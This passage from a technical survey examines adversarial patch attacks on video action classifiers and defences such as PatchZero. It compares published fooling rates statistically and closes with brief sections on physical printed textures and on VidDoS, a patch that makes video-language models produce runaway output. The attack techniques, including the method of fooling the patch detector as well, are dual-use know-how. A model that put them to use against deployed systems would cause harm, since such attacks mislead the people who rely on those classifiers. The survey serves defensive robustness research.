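Researchers need the classifier's accuracy on clean clips with the defence switched on to separate the effect of a patch from the errors the defence causes. Suppose an experiment starts with 100 clips that the undefended classifier labels correctly. The defence alone makes it mislabel 30 of them, and with patches added it mislabels 60. The fooling rate is 60%, but if the first 30 clips stay wrong, the patches caused only 30 additional errors, or 43% of the 70 clips that the defended classifier had labelled correctly.

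An attack that did nothing would have an untargeted fooling rate of 30% in this experiment, but a targeted rate close to zero, because accidental errors seldom match the target. Reporting the two rates separately would therefore have shown much of the information lost in the averages.

Xu and colleagues report accuracy on ImageNet photographs with and without an attack for PatchGuard, a defence that builds the classifier from features that each depend on only a small part of the image. PatchGuard correctly labelled 49.4% of photographs under attack and 60.4% when there was no patch, so most of its errors under attack didn't require a patch. The undefended classifier correctly labelled 81.6% of photographs without a patch.

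### Finding the patch and blanking it

PatchZero uses a second network to find the patch. This detector gives each pixel a probability of being part of a patch, and a threshold of 0.5 turns the probabilities into a predicted mask M̂. The defence enlarges the mask by a few pixels to catch missed edges and then fills it with x̄, the average colour of the dataset:

$$x' = (1-\hat M)\odot x_{adv} + \hat M \odot \bar x$$

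If the predicted mask is exactly right, masking removes the whole patch. The classifier needs no retraining, and the defender doesn't have to know the patch's size or shape in advance.

Xu and colleagues tested the defence with white-box attacks. Masked PGD (projected gradient descent) updates the patch's pixels as Rao, Stutz and Schiele do, but never moves the patch. With ℓ for the classifier's loss, each step is

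$$x^{(k+1)} = \mathrm{clip}\bigl(x^{(k)} + \alpha\, M\odot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \ell)\bigr)$$

In the video test, the attack ran for 20 steps with a step size α of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a pixel could go from black to white in five steps. Masked AutoPGD adjusts the step size as it runs.

The attacker also knows about the detector and tries to fool it at the same time. A small change to a probability usually doesn't move it across the detector's threshold, so the mask stays the same and the threshold provides no gradient. The attack therefore uses the real threshold to compute the output but replaces it with a smooth curve to compute the gradient.

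On ImageNet photographs, PatchZero's accuracy under masked PGD fell from 75.6% when the attacker ignored the detector to 55.5% when the attacker took it into account. Xu and colleagues train the detector first on patches aimed only at the classifier, then on patches aimed at both the classifier and the detector.

Older defences may look stronger than they are if they are tested only against attacks that weren't designed to get past them. Xu and colleagues cite a 2020 paper by Chiang and colleagues as proof that smoothing and watermark removal are ineffective. Chen and colleagues cite the same paper as finding that smoothing gave the best accuracy under attack of the defences it studied. Both claims can be true if even the best of those defences failed.

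The video test ran MARS, a published action-recognition network, on 202 clips from UCF-101. The patches covered 5% or 10% of the picture. Each clip had its patch at a random position that stayed the same in every frame. For comparison, Xu and colleagues tested H.264 video compression, which discards fine detail, and a perfect mask that blanked exactly the patched pixels. The table shows how many clips the network labelled correctly.

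| Defence | No patch | PGD, 5% | PGD, 10% | AutoPGD, 5% | AutoPGD, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.55% | 8.42% | 3.96% | 18.81% | 0.00% |
| H.264 compression | 94.55% | 21.29% | 6.44% | 12.87% | 0.99% |
| PatchZero | 94.55% | 81.68% | 82.67% | 73.27% | 76.24% |
| Perfect mask | 94.55% | 91.58% | 93.07% | 91.58% | 93.07% |

PatchZero did not reduce accuracy on clean clips. Against 5% AutoPGD patches, the defended network labelled 148 clips correctly, compared with 191 when there was no patch. A perfect mask would have raised the number to 185, so most of the loss comes from imperfect detection of the patch rather than from the mask hiding part of the action.

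Larger patches reduced accuracy more than smaller ones when the network was undefended, but not when it was defended with PatchZero. The defended network classified more clips correctly with 10% patches than with 5% patches, two more under PGD and six more under AutoPGD. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, although a larger patch may also be easier to detect.

Xu and colleagues write that AutoPGD is the stronger attack, which is true wherever PatchZero or compression was in use. Without a defence, however, the network was more accurate under 5% AutoPGD patches than under 5% PGD patches.

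Tang and colleagues object that PatchZero may misjudge where the patch is, and that filling the region may create a new adversarial example. The second problem looks minor for this network, because in the perfect-mask results, filling 5% or 10% of the picture changed the labels of only a few clips. Misjudging the patch's location is more serious, especially for patches that look natural.

The detector relies on the strong, unnatural texture that gradient-based attacks tend to produce. In one of the failures Xu and colleagues show, it missed a patch whose texture resembled the background. With a detector trained on PGD patches, accuracy on photographs was 81.1% against PGD but 71.7% against the subtler patches of the Carlini–Wagner attack. Training on the subtler patches raised accuracy against them to 77.4% and still gave 80.7% against PGD.

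STDE's patches could be even harder to detect, because they contain real video and may stand out only at their edges. A stylised logo has artificial colours, but so do many harmless logos. Xu and colleagues tested neither kind of patch.

A defender might not need to distinguish harmful logos from harmless ones. Blanking a small region at a random position reduced the network's accuracy so little that a defence could remove every logo it found near a corner and the network could still recognise most actions. Chen and colleagues similarly propose detecting and removing all overlaid text to defend against adversarial comments. Either approach would fail where the logo or text helps identify the action, and these papers test neither.

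### Training against patches and newer defences

Rao, Stutz and Schiele found that adversarial training, which adds attacked examples to the training data, made the photograph classifiers they tested much harder to fool. On video it takes a lot of computation, because a 20-step attack on every training clip adds about 20 forward and backward passes through the network for each ordinary one. Chen and colleagues consider it difficult to apply to video for this or similar reasons, and Tang and colleagues expect it to work poorly when the changes have no norm bound.

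Lo and Patel trained video classifiers against several kinds of attack, including patches. Their method, 3-BN, replaces each normalisation layer with three, and the network learns which to use for a given input. Another method from the same group, OUDefend, inserts modules between the layers to remove noise from the features. Xu and colleagues cite accuracies of 63.8% for 3-BN and 42.0% for OUDefend under a masked PGD attack that ran for only five steps, with patches covering only 1.2% of the picture. PatchZero did better against larger patches and a longer attack, but the classifiers differ, so the figures don't give an exact ranking.

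Training can also lower accuracy on inputs without a patch. Xu and colleagues found that it reduced this clean accuracy from 92.9% to 83.9% on satellite photographs, while PatchZero left it unchanged. *IPG* (2025), which trains object detectors on generated patches, also considers clean accuracy and resistance to attack together. Its training made the detectors more robust to both the patches and ordinary occlusions.

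*Fast Adversarial Training with Weak-to-Strong Spatial-Temporal Consistency in the Frequency Domain* (2025) addresses the amount of computation that adversarial training requires. *VideoPure* (2025) uses a diffusion model, a type of generative network, to clean videos before classification. This seems better suited to faint noise than to logos, since a model that reconstructs realistic video could well reconstruct the logo too. *VCR-Bench* (2026) is an open-source benchmark for the robustness of video classifiers, which could make it easier to test attacks and defences under the same conditions.

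Certified defences against patches, including the recent *CertMask* (2025), have mainly addressed still images. They are fairly easy to extend to video if the patch stays in one place, because the defence can apply each mask to the whole clip. A guarantee against patches that move or change from frame to frame would need a limit on how far they can move, or enough masks to cover every path they could take.

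## How far the reported numbers can be compared and carried over

The rates in these papers depend on the clips, the trained network and the query limit as well as on the patch. When several groups run the same attack, the differences between their results show how much these other factors matter.

### One attack, four results

Four groups ran the scrolling-comment attack on C3D with UCF-101, untargeted and with access to the score.

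| Source | Fooling rate | Clips | C3D's accuracy | Query limit | Average queries | Occluded area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 90.1% | 202 | 85.88% | not stated | 4,273 | 7.5% |
| Jiang and colleagues | 70.9% | 101 | 86.3% | 10,000 | 4,222 | 6.9% |
| Cao and colleagues | 83% | 100 | 83.54% | 300,000 | 4,612 | 7.5% |
| Tang and colleagues | 94% | 100 | 83.54% | 300,000 | 2,228 | 7.3% |

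Chance accounts for some of the spread, because another random sample of clips would have given a somewhat different rate. For a true fooling rate p and a sample of n clips, the standard error is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

About 95% of samples give a rate within two standard errors of the true rate. With 100 clips and a rate near 50%, the standard error is 5 points, so the margin is about ±10 points. With a rate near 94%, the margin shrinks to about ±5 points.

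The standard error of the difference between two separate samples is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. The gap between 90.1% and 70.9% is 19.2 points, with a standard error of 5.0, which is far too large to be due to chance alone. The 11-point gap between the two logo papers is 2.5 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation for it too. The original 90.1% is compatible with both 83% and 94%.

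The query limit may explain part of the low rate that Jiang and colleagues found. Chen and colleagues don't state their limit, but if it was the same for all their searches, it was above 10,000, because basin hopping averaged 10,473 queries. Their tuning tests allow a rough estimate. With two comments, 31.7% of clips resisted the attack and the average was 9,084 queries. With the final settings, 19.8% resisted and the average was 6,718. Suppose every failure used the whole limit L, and successes took s queries on average in both tests:

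$$0.317L + 0.683s = 9084, \qquad 0.198L + 0.802s = 6718$$

These equations give a limit of about 22,700 queries, more than twice the limit in the later test.

The same tuning tests bring the two papers' results closer together, because their success rate of 80.2% is within sampling error of 70.9%. The 90.1% may therefore be unusually high. If the test behind the 70.9% used one clip from each of the 101 classes, that figure can't be exact, since 71 successes make 70.3% and 72 make 71.3%.

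Patch area probably matters less. Jiang and colleagues gave competing attacks roughly the same occluded area, so the comments covered 6.9% of the picture instead of 7.5%. In the tuning tests, going from four comments to three cut the area by 1.8 percentage points and the fooling rate by 7, so a reduction of 0.6 points in area should lower the fooling rate by only two or three points.

None of this explains the gap between the two logo papers. They report accuracies for C3D and I3D on UCF-101 and HMDB-51 that are identical to the second decimal, so they probably used the same trained networks. They also use the same query limit. Both groups enlarged the batches and ran more rounds to make the comparison fairer to the comments, but they may have chosen different batch sizes and numbers of rounds. They may also have drawn different clips.

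### How LogoStyleFool fared as a baseline

LogoStyleFool's targeted success also changed between the paper that introduced it and the one that introduced its successor, SLA.

| Dataset and classifier | Original, clipped | Original, unclipped | Rerun by Tang and colleagues | SLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCF-101, C3D | 49% | 58% | 44% | 65% |
| UCF-101, I3D | 42% | 31% | 37% | 55% |
| HMDB-51, C3D | 63% | 73% | 46% | 76% |
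| HMDB-51, I3D | 69% | 64% | 43% | 66% |
| Average | 55.8% | 56.5% | 42.5% | 65.5% |

Tang and colleagues' rerun roughly agrees with the original on UCF-101 but falls short by 17 to 27 points on HMDB-51, or between 2.4 and 4 standard errors. They don't specify which of the two versions they reran, but the shortfall exceeds sampling error for both.

The loss occurs mainly in the last stage, the pixel search. Before that stage, LogoStyleFool reached the target on 11% to 18% of HMDB-51 clips in the original tests and on 11% to 12% in the rerun. The pixel search then added far fewer successes in the rerun than in the original tests. Harder target labels or different settings for the pixel search could have caused this.

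How much SLA improves on LogoStyleFool therefore depends on whether it is compared with the rerun or the original results. Averaged over these four combinations, SLA is 23 points ahead of the rerun but only 9 or 10 ahead of the original results. On HMDB-51, it has no clear advantage over the original results.

The clips in the later paper don't seem to have been harder to attack in general. Watermarks, plain rectangles and comments, the baselines used in both papers, had higher untargeted success in 11 of 12 comparisons. LogoStyleFool's success, both targeted and untargeted, fell in all eight comparisons with its clipped version. This may be because researchers tune a new attack more carefully than a baseline, even when they developed both.

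### When 65% and 57% are the same result

Against C3D on UCF-101, SLA reached the target on 65% of clips, and the coloured squares of *Sparse-RS* reached it on 57%. If each rate came from its own sample of 100 clips, the 8-point difference would have a standard error of 6.9 points, and the 95% confidence interval for SLA's advantage would run from about −5 to 21 points. Detecting a real difference of this size with 80% probability would require about 580 clips per attack.

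If both attacks were run on the same clips, a paired comparison could settle the question with fewer clips. If, out of 100 clips, SLA alone succeeded on 10, *Sparse-RS* alone succeeded on 2, and the rest had the same outcome under both, that split would be unlikely by chance. If the split were 24 to 16, the difference would still be 8 points, but chance could easily produce it. The published rates don't distinguish these cases, so researchers would have to report the outcome for each clip.

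Combining results also reduces sampling error. Tang and colleagues ran targeted attacks on two classifiers with four datasets. Across the eight combinations, SLA succeeded on an average of 52.9% of clips and *Sparse-RS* on 54.1%. The standard error of this difference is about 2.4 points, so the two attacks are tied. SLA may have advantages in its appearance and in its average number of queries, which was lower in five of the eight combinations.

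In contrast, SLA's lead over the rerun of LogoStyleFool exceeds two standard errors in all eight combinations, but it is uncertain how well the rerun represents LogoStyleFool.

The Kinetics-700 results are further evidence that a large number of labels doesn't by itself explain low targeted success. Against C3D, SLA succeeded on 54% of clips with 700 labels and 39% with 400, a gap of slightly more than two standard errors.

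### The conflicting ablations

Without the size penalty, targeted success rose from 49% to 55% in clipped LogoStyleFool but fell from 65% to 58% in SLA. Without the corner penalty, it rose to 53% in clipped LogoStyleFool and fell to 62% in SLA.

The changes range from 3 to 7 points in magnitude, with a standard error of about 7 each, so neither paper shows that a penalty affects final targeted success. The disagreement between the papers is also within sampling error. Their changes for the size penalty go in opposite directions and differ by 13 points, with a standard error of nearly 10.

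The evidence of an effect is stronger before the pixel changes. Several altered versions of each attack differ only in the last stage, so their earlier results can be combined with those of the full attack. The last column combines the runs without the size penalty and without the corner penalty.

| Success before pixel changes | Both penalties | One penalty removed |
|---|---|---|
| LogoStyleFool, targeted | 10% of 400 attacks | 18% of 200 attacks |
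| LogoStyleFool, untargeted | 81.5% of 400 | 92% of 200 |
| SLA, targeted | 9% of 200 | 10% of 200 |
| SLA, untargeted | 81% of 200 | 81% of 200 |

LogoStyleFool's gains of 8 and 10.5 points are 2.6 and 3.8 standard errors, so the penalties probably lower its early success. SLA shows almost no change. In a direct comparison of the two attacks, only the untargeted difference exceeds sampling error, and the margin is small. These standard errors are approximate because the runs probably reused the same clips.

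The results on the size penalty may conflict because removing it changed SLA's logos much less than LogoStyleFool's. Without the penalty, LogoStyleFool's average logo in targeted attacks grew by 51%. In the expanded version of the SLA paper, Tang and colleagues report 853 pixels for the full attack and 917 without the penalty, an increase of 8%. The 853 figure doesn't match the occluded area they report, which corresponds to 612 pixels, so the real change may be larger.

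This explanation doesn't apply to the corner penalty. Removing the penalty moved targeted logos about 25 pixels farther from the corner in both attacks, but raised early success only in LogoStyleFool.

### From C3D to newer classifiers

The four attack papers test convolutional and recurrent networks, mostly on 16 frames. Newer classifiers often use transformers, which use attention to relate parts of the video across space and time, and many learn from unlabelled video before they learn action labels.

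*VCR-Bench* includes 30 classifiers, many of them transformers, and 14 attacks, but no patch attacks. Its results are still a reason not to predict robustness from accuracy or network type. UniFormerV2 labelled 86.7% of clean Kinetics-400 clips correctly, and targeted attacks on it succeeded 68.9% of the time on average. TSM, an older convolutional network, labelled only 63.1% correctly, but attacks on it succeeded just 54.9% of the time. For a version of TSM with non-local layers, the attack success rate was 64.2%.

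These attacks make small changes throughout the frame, so the ranking may not hold for patches.

Even a classifier with the same name can behave differently between papers. TPN's accuracy on Kinetics-400 is 77.3% in the tests by Jiang and colleagues and 63.1% in *VCR-Bench*. Different trained weights, clips or ways of sampling frames could explain the gap. *VCR-Bench* fixes these choices and publishes the settings, though its main tests also use only 100 videos.

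Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Across Viewpoints and Time*, tested patches on newer networks. They designed a single texture to be printed and attached to an object, such as a box that someone picks up. It had to work in many videos, without further adjustment, as the object and camera moved. In frame t, the attacked picture is

$$\tilde{x}_t = (1-M_t)\odot x_t + M_t \odot \mathcal{W}_{H_t}(\delta)$$

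This is the formula for an ordinary patch with one addition. The homography H_t describes how a flat surface appears from the camera's position, and $\mathcal{W}$ uses it to move, resize and tilt the texture δ. The mask M_t leaves out any part that a hand or another object hides.

The attack is white-box. Changes to the texture that strengthen the attack on one video often weaken it on another, so Xia and colleagues optimise the texture in two stages. The first stage makes the network's internal features for different attacked videos more similar to one another than to the features of the clean videos. The second lowers the probability of the correct label, giving more weight to videos where less of the texture is visible.

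They optimised a separate texture for each network on 184 clips from Something-Something V2, a dataset of people handling objects, and tested it on 144 others. The table gives the share of correctly labelled test clips that each texture caused the network to mislabel. EOT is an older method that optimises a patch over many possible views.

| Texture | V-JEPA2 | VideoMAE | InternVideo2 |
|---|---|---|---|
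| Plain black | 5.6% | 10.8% | 2.9% |
| Random | 4.9% | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| EOT | 30.6% | 16.9% | 13.2% |
| Xia and colleagues | 34.7% | 17.7% | 25.7% |

All the textures had the same size and followed the same paths, so the comparison isolates the effect of appearance. On V-JEPA2 and InternVideo2, the optimised texture did far better than plain black. On VideoMAE, it led black by 6.9 points. Even if all 144 clips counted, that lead is within sampling error when the samples are treated as independent.

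These rates don't show that transformers resist patches better than C3D, because the attacks differed. The texture had to work on unseen videos, while the logo and comment attacks searched for a new patch for each clip. But the texture was designed with access to gradients, which the other two attacks lacked. A direct comparison would need the same attack on both kinds of network.

Vulnerability also varies between closely related networks. In a second test, the networks had to predict the next action in kitchen videos. The texture from Xia and colleagues caused errors on 26.1% of previously correct test clips for V-JEPA2 and 67.1% for a smaller network from the V-JEPA2.1 family. A black texture caused errors on at most 5.0%.

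### Models that answer in words

A video-language model outputs text instead of choosing from a fixed list of labels, so "any wrong label" no longer fully defines a successful attack. The model might name the right action but describe the scene wrongly, or fail to finish its answer.

*VidDoS* (2026) describes an attack that inserts one patch at the same position in every frame to make the model produce long, repetitive output. The patch is universal, meaning the attacker optimises it once on a set of training videos and then reuses it on others.

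Patches may work well against video-language models because these models usually sample only some frames and compress their features before producing text. According to *VidDoS*, this weakens faint noise spread over the whole picture more than it weakens a concentrated patch. But a patch that keeps a model generating text might not make it name the wrong action, so it's still unclear how well logos or comments would work.

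*CAVALRY-V* (2025) studies how attacks transfer from one video-language model to another. It trains a generator on a large dataset to produce changes that mislead several models, then adapts it to video and language. The generator perturbs the picture rather than adding a patch. Apart from work on overlaid text, there appears to be no published test of how a patch's position, size or appearance affects the action a video-language model outputs.

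### Using a patch without new queries

A patch could also fool a classifier that the attacker never queried. The main experiments in the four attack papers don't measure this, because each attack searches for its patch by querying the same classifier it has to fool. Tang and colleagues describe SLA as a one-on-one attack that makes a separate patch for each video.

The texture by Xia and colleagues and the border by Żołna and colleagues both work on unseen videos, but neither result shows what happens when the classifier changes. Xia and colleagues optimised their texture separately for each network, and Żołna and colleagues report their result for the same classifier that supplied the gradients for training the border.

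Some kinds of patch might transfer to other classifiers better than others. A piece of a real billiards video contains evidence that many classifiers should recognise. The attack chooses the pixel changes inside a logo using one classifier's scores, so those changes may not affect another classifier. Researchers could test this by submitting finished patches from each attack once to several other classifiers and reporting targeted and untargeted success separately.

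### Re-encoding, resizing and cropping

The main experiments also don't re-encode or resize a clip after the search ends, though either step could weaken a patch.

H.264 compression did little to stop the white-box patches that Xu and colleagues tested. Those patches had strong, unrestricted colours, so the result may not apply to the smaller pixel changes inside a stylised logo.

Resizing weakened Żołna and colleagues' one-pixel border far more than their four-pixel one, so a logo's broad areas of colour should also survive resizing better than changes to single pixels.

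Cropping can remove part of a logo near the edge of the frame. If a system trimmed 11 pixels from each edge of a 112 × 112 frame before classification, a 24 × 24 logo exactly in the corner would keep only 13 × 13 pixels, or 29% of its area, while the same logo in the centre would remain whole. The corner penalty could therefore make a logo less robust to cropping, and tests on uncropped clips would not show this.

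*VCR-Bench* tests crop-resize as a defence against attacks that change the whole frame. Averaged over classifiers, crop-resize lowered one attack's success rate from 93.0% to 87.5% and another's from 87.5% to 24.5%. Its effect varies so much between these two full-frame attacks that the results can't replace tests on patches.

### Patches filmed by a camera

Chen et al. and Tang et al. both describe patch attacks as practical in the physical world, but their main experiments insert comments and logos digitally. A printed patch also has to work despite camera noise and changes in lighting, distance and viewing angle.

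In an older white-box attack, described in *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models*, Hoory, Shapira and colleagues attached flat screens to a car and switched between patches according to the camera's position. They optimised each patch for a particular viewing angle, randomly varying brightness and contrast and adding noise during training. They needed several screens because no single position on a car is visible from every side.

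YOLOv2, an object detector, failed to identify the car correctly in up to 90% of frames. Patches made for one model of car still misled the same detector up to 71% of the time on another model, so the second figure measures transfer between cars.

These rates can't be carried over to video classifiers. YOLOv2 detects objects in each frame separately, while a video classifier combines many frames into one label, so a few frames with a clear view of the action might be enough to preserve the correct label. Hoory and colleagues also switched the patches by hand during filming instead of using a system that tracks the camera.

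Xia and colleagues filmed printed textures and tested video models on the recordings. Their collection has 348 clips, none of which they used to optimise the texture. They recorded each scene in three versions: one clean, one with the printed texture, and one with a white patch of the same size in the same place. The white patch makes it easier to trace how the surface moves and when something covers it. A separate group of people confirmed that the actions were still recognisable.

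Tang and colleagues conclude that a single printed texture can also disrupt these models when filmed. The percentages in the table above come from textures rendered into existing videos, so they don't measure how much less effective the textures become when printed and filmed. Later researchers can use the recorded surface paths to test other textures under identical viewing conditions. They could also use the same method to compare different sizes and attachment points, or to test a stylised logo on a person's clothing, as Tang and colleagues suggest.
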